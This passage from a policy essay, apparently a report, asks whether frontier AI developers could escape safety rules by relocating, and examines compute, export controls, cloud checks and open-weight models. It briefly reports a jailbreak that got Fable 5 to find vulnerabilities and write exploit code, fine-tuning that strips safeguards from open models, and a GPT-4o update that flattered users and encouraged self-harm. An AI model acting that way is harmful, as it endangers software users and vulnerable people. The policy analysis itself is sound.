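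Electricity is harder to replace than chips. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and up to another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Together these exceed Austria's average electricity use of roughly eight gigawatts. Some of Anthropic's power terms run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. The company also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. These would make it less dependent on the cloud companies, but it could not move them abroad.

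### Researchers, investors and customers

Researchers can move more easily, and many have done so before. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, about the same proportion as had taken it in the United States. A country with generous visas might attract some of them. But a developer needs most of a team to move together, and anyone who refuses can join a competitor in San Francisco.

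Money also crosses borders easily, but few places can supply enough of it. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, in a round led by four American investment firms (Anthropic, 2026). By October it had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could afford the direct costs of moving, but it would have difficulty raising the next few hundred billion dollars while in dispute with the country that has the largest capital market.

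Customers are a more immediate constraint. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and eight of the ten largest American companies pay for its models. These customers can leave at any time, while the company's commitments to its suppliers are firm, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A bank that had built its software around Claude would have to ask whether Anthropic could keep supplying it after moving abroad.

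Anthropic, however, has grown despite a dispute with its home government. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued the government and stayed in San Francisco. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17 billion in the third quarter.

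A developer's legal seat is the easiest thing to move. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* cites Tesla and SpaceX, which moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas but remained subject to federal law. Even moving the seat abroad would have less effect than it appears to, because American courts could still reach the offices and staff that stayed in the United States. American tax law also generally treats a company as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the foreign company that replaces it.

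The table compares the two businesses. The ratings are rough judgements.

| What the company needs | Offshore casino, around 2000 | Frontier developer, 2026 | How hard for the developer to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | A licence for $75,000–100,000 a year | A Delaware company | Easy, but with little effect |
| Computing | A few servers | Hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts | Hard before the contracts end |
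| Power | An office supply | Several gigawatts | Very hard |
| Staff | About 25 per licensed operator in Antigua | Specialised research teams | Moderately hard |
| Capital | Modest before the London listings | Tens of billions of dollars at a time | Moderately hard |
| Customers | Individual gamblers | Mostly businesses | Hard if the home state objects |

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government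 acted after it learned of Amazon's findings. Someone had also published a jailbreak on X on 10 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

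The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It left its other models running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

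Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor. It found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of outside security executives had signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

Anthropic's staff went to Washington to negotiate. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to important new models, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and set aside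 compute for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the Commerce Department's decision to these commitments.

This happened much faster than in the gambling cases. PokerStars kept serving Americans for more than four years after the 2006 Act, and its founder stayed free for eight years after prosecutors charged him. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the government's order but obeyed it the same evening. The government did not have to arrest anyone or ask another country for help, because the company and its main suppliers were already within its reach.

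The case is weaker evidence about safety rules. The order was an emergency restriction on foreigners, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The company also had reasons to settle beyond the order itself. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility could have obstructed Anthropic's plans to sell shares. And 18 days is too short to show whether a developer would move, so a ban lasting a year would have been a better test.

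### Austria's invitation

A developer could now have a reason to leave the United States unrelated to safety rules. The valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), and foreign customers had just learned that a letter from the US government could cut them off overnight.

Austria tried to take advantage of this. In a letter reported on 28 June, Alexander Pröll, the country's state secretary for digitalisation, proposed to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, that EU countries jointly explore ways to bring Anthropic to Europe. He suggested attracting it with capital, a predictable legal system and access to European customers. He did not explain how to do this and admitted that people would doubt it was possible, according to *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US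 curbs on AI access* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune.

The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the idea unrealistic, arguing that Anthropic is a patriotic company and that Trump would probably retaliate. The practical obstacles look at least as serious. Anthropic would have had to give the model to colleagues in Vienna, many of them foreign nationals, which the order forbade. It would also have needed chips, and its main suppliers were American companies that the Commerce Department could have sent a similar letter. To escape the order by relocating, Anthropic would have had to leave before it arrived, when it had less reason to go.

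Austria's offer also differed from Antigua's. The EU regulates AI more strictly than the US federal government does, so a company moving to Austria would have accepted heavier rules in exchange for protection from sudden orders, which is closer to seeking refuge than to jurisdictional arbitrage. This suggests that developers may value predictable rules as well as light ones.

At first, Europe could not secure access to Anthropic's Mythos even for its own officials. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on 1 July that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access, despite Anthropic's invitation to use it. Europe does have some leverage, as The Decoder notes, because the American market alone might not pay for the developers' data centres.

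### Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq

Anthropic became more exposed to American law on 19 November 2026, when it sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press described as the biggest initial public offering ever. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company was already incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco. The Nasdaq listing also requires it to keep disclosing its finances and risks. Shareholders can sue if it misleads them, and regulators can suspend trading in its shares.

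The gambling companies listed in London are a useful precedent. In 2006 they gave up their American customers to keep their listings, so they could obey American law by leaving one foreign market. Anthropic could not do the same, because its listing and head office are in the country whose government it would be defying.

The pressure began before the listing. In June, Semafor observed that it was hard to sell shares in a company worth nearly $1 trillion while one of its key products was off the market. Outside shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic's management to settle a dispute, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share. But a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise the money it owes its suppliers.

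### What a safety rule would have to cost

Published estimates of compliance costs are tiny by comparison. The highest that Yew and colleagues cite for the AI Act is €400,000, about what Anthropic earned every four minutes in the third quarter of 2026. That estimate is for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that worked on the underlying estimates for the European Commission, objected that it exaggerated what most companies would pay. The duties on frontier models differ and probably cost more to meet, since they include testing for dangerous behaviour and protecting the model from hackers.

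The next example applies the relocation inequality to a frontier developer that is thinking of leaving the United States to escape a federal rule. The developer has annual revenue of $70 billion. American customers provide half of that revenue, and businesses provide 80% of that half. The developer loses 40% of its total revenue if the government effectively bars American businesses from buying its models, and 4% if the government barely enforces the ban. Moving costs $30 billion, and expected penalties are $5 billion. The annual revenue and the 80% share from businesses are close to Anthropic's, and the other figures are invented.

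Assuming constant revenue and no discounting, leaving costs $175 billion over five years if the government enforces the ban and $49 billion if it barely enforces it.

| Illustrative rule | Cost of complying over five years, $ billion | Cheaper course if the ban is enforced | Cheaper course if it is barely enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, reports and security costing 1% of revenue | 3.5 | Stay | Stay |
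| Repeated release delays costing 20% of revenue | 70 | Stay | Move |
| Ban on the next generation of models, costing 60% of revenue | 210 | Move | Move |

The first row favors critics of regulation, because 1% of revenue is $700 million a year, more than a thousand times the €400,000 estimate. The example also treats lost revenue as lost profit, which is less of an exaggeration here than for most companies because a developer with fixed computing contracts saves little when customers leave. The last row probably makes moving look too easy, because a government determined enough to ban the next generation of models would also try to stop the developer from taking its chips and models abroad.

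Similar arithmetic applies to a developer that wants to avoid a European rule by leaving the European market. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from Europe, it would give up $14 billion a year to save $700 million.

### Warnings that developers will leave

AI companies have warned that rules could drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI announced a Dublin office later that year. In 2024 OpenAI argued that a proposed California safety law could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed that bill, but a narrower state law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic was still in San Francisco when it published its prospectus that October. This is weak evidence that developers will tolerate regulation,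 because the law is fairly light.

OpenAI also seems to have considered a move, for reasons unrelated to safety testing. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that its executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to its plans to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and reached an agreement with the state's attorney general the following month. A threat to leave can persuade a government to weaken a rule even if the company would lose heavily by leaving, so these warnings are a poor guide to what developers will do.

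In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that investment flows towards regulated markets and that clear rules reduce uncertainty. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which supports the narrower claim that moderate compliance costs seldom drive an industry abroad. The claim that regulation attracts investment is harder to accept for frontier AI, because so much of the money has gone to American companies while the federal government was removing safety requirements.

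*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Online gambling developed similarly, as newcomers took a market that the established American casinos avoided. A rule can therefore lose its effect even if every existing developer stays. For frontier AI, this depends on whether newcomers can get enough chips and talent, and China already has several developers that can.

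Smaller AI companies have moved. Manus, a Chinese company that built an AI agent on other developers' models, relocated to Singapore in 2025 and in December agreed to sell itself to Meta. It did not have to move vast computing capacity. But in January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would review the deal, so the company had not fully escaped Chinese jurisdiction.

AI itself may make larger developers more mobile. *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that as AI agents do more of a company's work, a greater share of its "labour" will be able to move between data centres. Anthropic's prospectus gives this some support, since it reports that the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. A developer with fewer essential researchers would have fewer people to persuade to emigrate, but it would also depend more on compute,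 which is one of the hardest things to move.

### New data centres abroad

A developer can train models abroad without moving its headquarters. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of a campus planned to reach five gigawatts. OpenAI stayed in San Francisco, and exporting the chips required American approval. The deal gave OpenAI access to land, power and Gulf money, but the company remained subject to American law.

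If lawmakers wrote a rule that applied to data centres in the United States, a developer could avoid it by training in Abu Dhabi, but it could not avoid a rule that applied to the company itself, as California's law does for developers that the state can reach. American inspectors could not enter the data centre in Abu Dhabi, but they could still demand records from the company's staff in the United States and punish the company for withholding them. BetonSports had the reverse arrangement, with staff in Costa Rica and some servers in Miami, and prosecutors pursued what it still had in the United States.

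The location of computing could still shift considerably over time. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations by the end of 2030, and its chip leases last about five years. If developers put most of their new capacity abroad, most of their compute could be outside the United States within a decade, even if nobody dismantled an American data centre. The new host states would then have power over the developers too, because they could cut off the electricity or seize the chips in a dispute.

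## Chips and data centres as points of control

An offshore casino could run on a few ordinary servers from any supplier, so governments could not control online gambling through its hardware. A frontier AI developer needs many thousands of specialised chips, and after moving abroad it would have to keep buying new ones to stay competitive. A government that can stop those purchases would therefore keep some control over the developer after it moved.

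*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the best-known case for using this chokepoint, based on four properties of compute. Governments can detect large AI clusters, which fill big data centres and use a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse chips to a particular buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people. Computing power is easy to measure and report. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

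### From lithography machine to cloud account

The chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. Manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan use the machines to produce chips that other companies design. Server makers then assemble the chips into computers, which data centre operators use themselves or rent out through cloud accounts.

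| Link in the chain | Main suppliers | Governments with the most direct power |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands; United States, through American parts |
| Chip fabrication | Mostly TSMC | Taiwan; United States, through American tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom; Huawei in China | United States; China |
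| Servers and resale | Many manufacturers, distributors and resellers | Wherever each company operates |
| Data centres | Cloud companies and specialist operators | The state where the building stands |
| Cloud accounts | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms | Wherever the provider has offices or assets |

The United States has power over several links in the supply chain outside its territory. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims control over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the latest regulations keep this claim worldwide. Bookmakers in Antigua could ignore the Wire Act even though it also applied abroad, but TSMC cannot easily ignore American export law, because it depends on American equipment and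 sells mostly to American customers.

The supply chain becomes much wider after the chips leave the factory. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, says that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is another opportunity for smuggling. Most chip factories are outside the United States, so American officers have few chances to intercept a shipment.

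### Export licences

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on applications. The requirement applies to anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them from another country or transfers them within a foreign country. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, ten times the maximum for a count under the Wire Act.

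The controls also apply to Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever it operates. Without this rule, a Chinese developer could have bought chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement was still in force, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). But it let data centres that might have received chips without a licence keep using them until further notice.

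A January 2025 regulation, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* discusses, also required chip factories to check who had designed the advanced chips they were producing. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a factory could show that a chip from an unapproved designer was not restricted. These checks are meant to stop a Chinese company from designing its own AI chip and having TSMC make it.

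A government can also relax its controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that the change would give China more high-end chips and make enforcement harder.

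The Chinese government then held up the trade by not approving large-scale imports, and by late November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Beijing may want to protect its own chip industry. The stockpile has about as much AI computing power as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to the leading estimate, so a change in licensing policy can matter as much as years of smuggling.

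### How many chips smugglers have moved

That estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch also built a statistical model, which gives a median of 660,000.

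CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives an earlier estimate from a similar model. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* uses customs records instead. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods, but this gap is unusually large.

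| Source | Period | Estimate of smuggling to China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, documented cases | To end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, statistical model | To end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 |
| Estimate cited by Tavenner | 2024–25 | More than 450,000 chips |
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| Juniewicz, Malaysian route only | 2024–25 | About $3 billion worth |

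Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of all the AI compute in China. This implies that lawful purchases and Chinese factories supplied around 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If that figure is right, Epoch's full range of estimates would mean that 18% to 55% of China's AI compute was smuggled.

The quantity is small compared with what American developers can buy. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, in the form of the TPU chips it makes with Google. The median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 equals about one month of that output. Export controls have failed to keep advanced chips out of China, but they have probably kept Chinese developers from buying nearly as many as American developers do.

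Tavenner compares 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. Many different owners hold the chips, which makes them less useful for training one very large model. This is only partly reassuring for a safety rule, because a determined government might be able to bring enough of them together.

American prosecutors have pursued some of the sellers in five cases, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In October 2026, a contractor tied to the American server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers (Holloway, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*, 2026). The same month, the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company over a similar but smaller trade (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling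 More Than $300 Million*, 2026). American police could reach these defendants, as they could BetonSports's chief executive, but they cannot reach buyers in China.

Feldgoise says BIS cannot hope to stop all smuggling and aims to disrupt the largest rings. By that standard, cases worth billions of dollars are a success, although they also show how much the smugglers moved before being caught.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

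Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could lawfully rent them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a January 2009 opinion that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore install thousands of Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies under restrictions.

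The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect before the public could comment. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

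The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold.

At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. The BIS limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one foreign data centre without a licence.

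Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should matter to their operators even if they never visit the United States. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

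It is too early to know how well the rule works, and BIS may revise it after comments close on 19 January 2027. One weakness is that the duty depends on what a seller or data centre knows about its customers, and a customer may hide who owns it. A headquarters test also gives companies a reason to move their headquarters, as Manus did when it left China for Singapore. This may be partly why the rule requires sellers and data centres to investigate customers' direct and indirect ownership. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so BIS would need records from several suppliers to notice a company that rented smaller amounts from each.

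Export controls generally do not cover sales inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based in America had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The new rule should cover some of these resales, because it requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of smuggling.

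### A developer that moved to Singapore

The licence requirement for those five countries exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent, if the exporter files certain reports. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Singapore to escape American safety rules would lose this exemption, and its suppliers would need the US government's permission to ship it more chips. BIS wrote the rule to stop smuggling to China, but it would also make this kind of jurisdictional arbitrage harder.

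A move to Vienna would be easier at present. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule abolished it. But the commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five, so the United States could restrict shipments to Austria after a developer had moved there, though this might cause a dispute with the EU.

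The November rule also removed an unenforced control on exporting a model's trained parameters. The Commerce Department can still act against a particular model, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access in June 2026.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

A developer that rents its chips must open an account with a cloud company, which can ask who the customer is. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed giving these companies a role like the one banks have in preventing money laundering. They would verify the identity of large customers, keep records, and help the government enforce its rules by cutting off customers who broke them.

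Cloud companies would also have to recognise large training runs. They could do this without reading a customer's code or data, because training a large model keeps many connected chips busy for weeks in a distinctive pattern. They could then estimate the size of the run from their own billing records:

operations = chips × maximum speed × share of maximum speed achieved × time

A run on 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. A cloud company could report the run while it was under way, even if the developer never intended to release the model. This would help because the AI Act mostly does not reach models that developers keep for their own use.

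American law still contains only parts of this proposal. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but it had not finished the rules when President Biden left office. The November 2026 rule now requires data centres with advanced American chips to investigate whether their customers have Chinese owners. That duty serves export control and does not include checking whether customers follow any safety rule.

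Congress has considered going further. The Institute for Security and Technology reported in February 2026 that a bill to bring remote access under export controls would require stricter identity checks. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to NewKerala's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would help companies that already want to cooperate, but it would do little about data centre operators that prefer not to know who their customers are.

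There is little direct evidence of how well identity checks on cloud customers work, but banks' record with gambling payments gives some idea. Banks could afford to refuse even lawful gambling payments, whereas a cloud company would lose more revenue by refusing a large customer. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip an hour, a customer renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days would pay about $43 million. Cloud companies will probably refuse too few customers unless they face penalties of a similar size.

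When it screens for gambling payments, a bank has to trust a merchant category code, whereas a cloud company can observe how a customer is using its chips. A cloud company also has fewer large customers to watch. A regulator could start with the few customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model and leave everyone else alone.

### Checking where chips are

Export licences and identity checks work better if the government knows where the chips are. CSET assessed five ways to find out: visiting the data centre, having owners mail chips in for inspection, inspecting by video, using software that keeps an inventory, and locating chips electronically. It judged whether each method's results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The only methods that met all four criteria were physical inspections and the kind of electronic location check that measures how long a chip takes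 to answer a signal.

Satellite positioning is unsuitable for verifying chip locations because its signals cannot get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Video inspections are cheaper than in-person visits, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that owners could stage them or use AI to fake the video feed.

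The electronic check that passed CSET's test works as follows.

1. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip.
2. The chip replies with proof of its identity.
3. The server measures the time between sending the signal and receiving the reply.
4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the server can calculate the greatest possible distance to the chip.

That distance is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, and *t* is the round-trip time. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur and the server is in Singapore. If the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 km from the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China.

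A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network can delay a signal from a chip that is where it should be. Officials would have to treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate. The test also depends on keeping secret the key that the chip uses to prove its identity, since another machine with a copy of the key could answer in its place.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare this method with physical inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, though this result depends on the costs and detection rates that the researchers chose. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up suspicious results.

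In November 2026 there was no general duty in force to verify where chips were, and Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act to its annual defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version in March that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips going abroad. The department could choose among several mechanisms, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips themselves.

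This choice matters because an attestation is a company's own statement about where its chips are, so it has the same weakness as the category codes that casinos gave to banks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires inspections to be only "periodic", which would let owners prepare for them. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound, and the department could address it by making some visits without notice.

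The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Transformer reports that Nvidia has said its chips can already gather the necessary data, which weakens the industry's technical objection.

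A requirement for new exports would not affect chips already smuggled. Those chips would become less important fairly quickly if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, because the chips sold in the first year of the requirement would have more computing power than all the AI chips sold before it.

### Cheaper training and Chinese chips

All three instruments become less useful as developers learn to train models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The 760 H100s in the earlier example could train it in about a year instead of ten, and their owner would never cross the November rule's threshold.

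Supporters of compute controls can answer that the largest developers benefit from cheaper training too. If new dangers appear first in the most expensive models, controls give governments time to study them and prepare before smaller developers catch up. But this argument supports controls only as a way to delay dangerous abilities. A government that wanted to prevent those abilities altogether would have to keep lowering its compute thresholds until they covered ordinary businesses.

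Chinese chip production could also weaken the controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. Epoch thought this was too few for frontier training, since several developers had to share them and many had defects. Chinese manufacturers have had time to improve since then, and the export controls give Chinese developers a reason to buy domestic chips.

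*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Losing that lead could matter even more for jurisdictional arbitrage. If Huawei eventually sold competitive chips abroad in large numbers, a developer could move to a state with weak safety rules without needing American suppliers. Cutting off that developer's chip supply would then require both the United States and China to restrict sales.

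### Countries outside the supply chain

Payment blocking and chip controls have nearly opposite strengths. The United States had thousands of banks in 2006, and some were willing to handle gambling money. But every country regulates its own banks, so Norway could order its banks to stop payments on its own authority. The top of the chip industry has fewer companies to supervise, and a developer cannot replace an Nvidia chip as easily as a gambler can open an e-wallet, but only a handful of governments can give those companies orders.

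A country such as Kenya or New Zealand can inspect data centres on its own territory and make them identify their customers. But it needs the US government's help to stop Nvidia from supplying a developer in a neighbouring state that has no safety rules, and the US government may have different priorities. The American controls depend mainly on the destination of the chips and the nationality of the buyer. They do not depend on whether a developer tests its models, and they put no pressure on an American developer that ignores another country's safety law.

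The EU is in a stronger position because ASML is Dutch. In 2019 the Netherlands did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China. But withholding lithography machines is a slow and imprecise way to enforce a safety rule. A chip factory can keep using the machines it already has, and the eventual chip shortage would affect all of its customers, including developers that had obeyed the rule.

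## Models that can be downloaded, and how much leakage matters

Cutting off a developer's chips hinders its next model but does not affect those it has already published. An open-weight model is a set of files, and a copy works for as long as its owner has hardware to run it on. To serve gamblers, an offshore casino must keep its website up, take deposits and pay winners, and a government can interrupt each of these. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without an account, a payment abroad or an internet connection.

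According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to the most capable systems, developers who host a model themselves can monitor how people use it, cut off abusers, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. They lose these powers over any copy that somebody downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the website Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

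A model's safeguards also become unreliable once it is published. Users can leave out any separate filter that checks requests and answers. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but often only slightly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

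A frontier developer would find it hard to leave the United States, which weakens the argument's first premise for closed models. But this does little to protect against open models from developers already abroad. Once such a developer publishes its model files in one country that allows it, people almost everywhere else can download them.

### How far behind open models are

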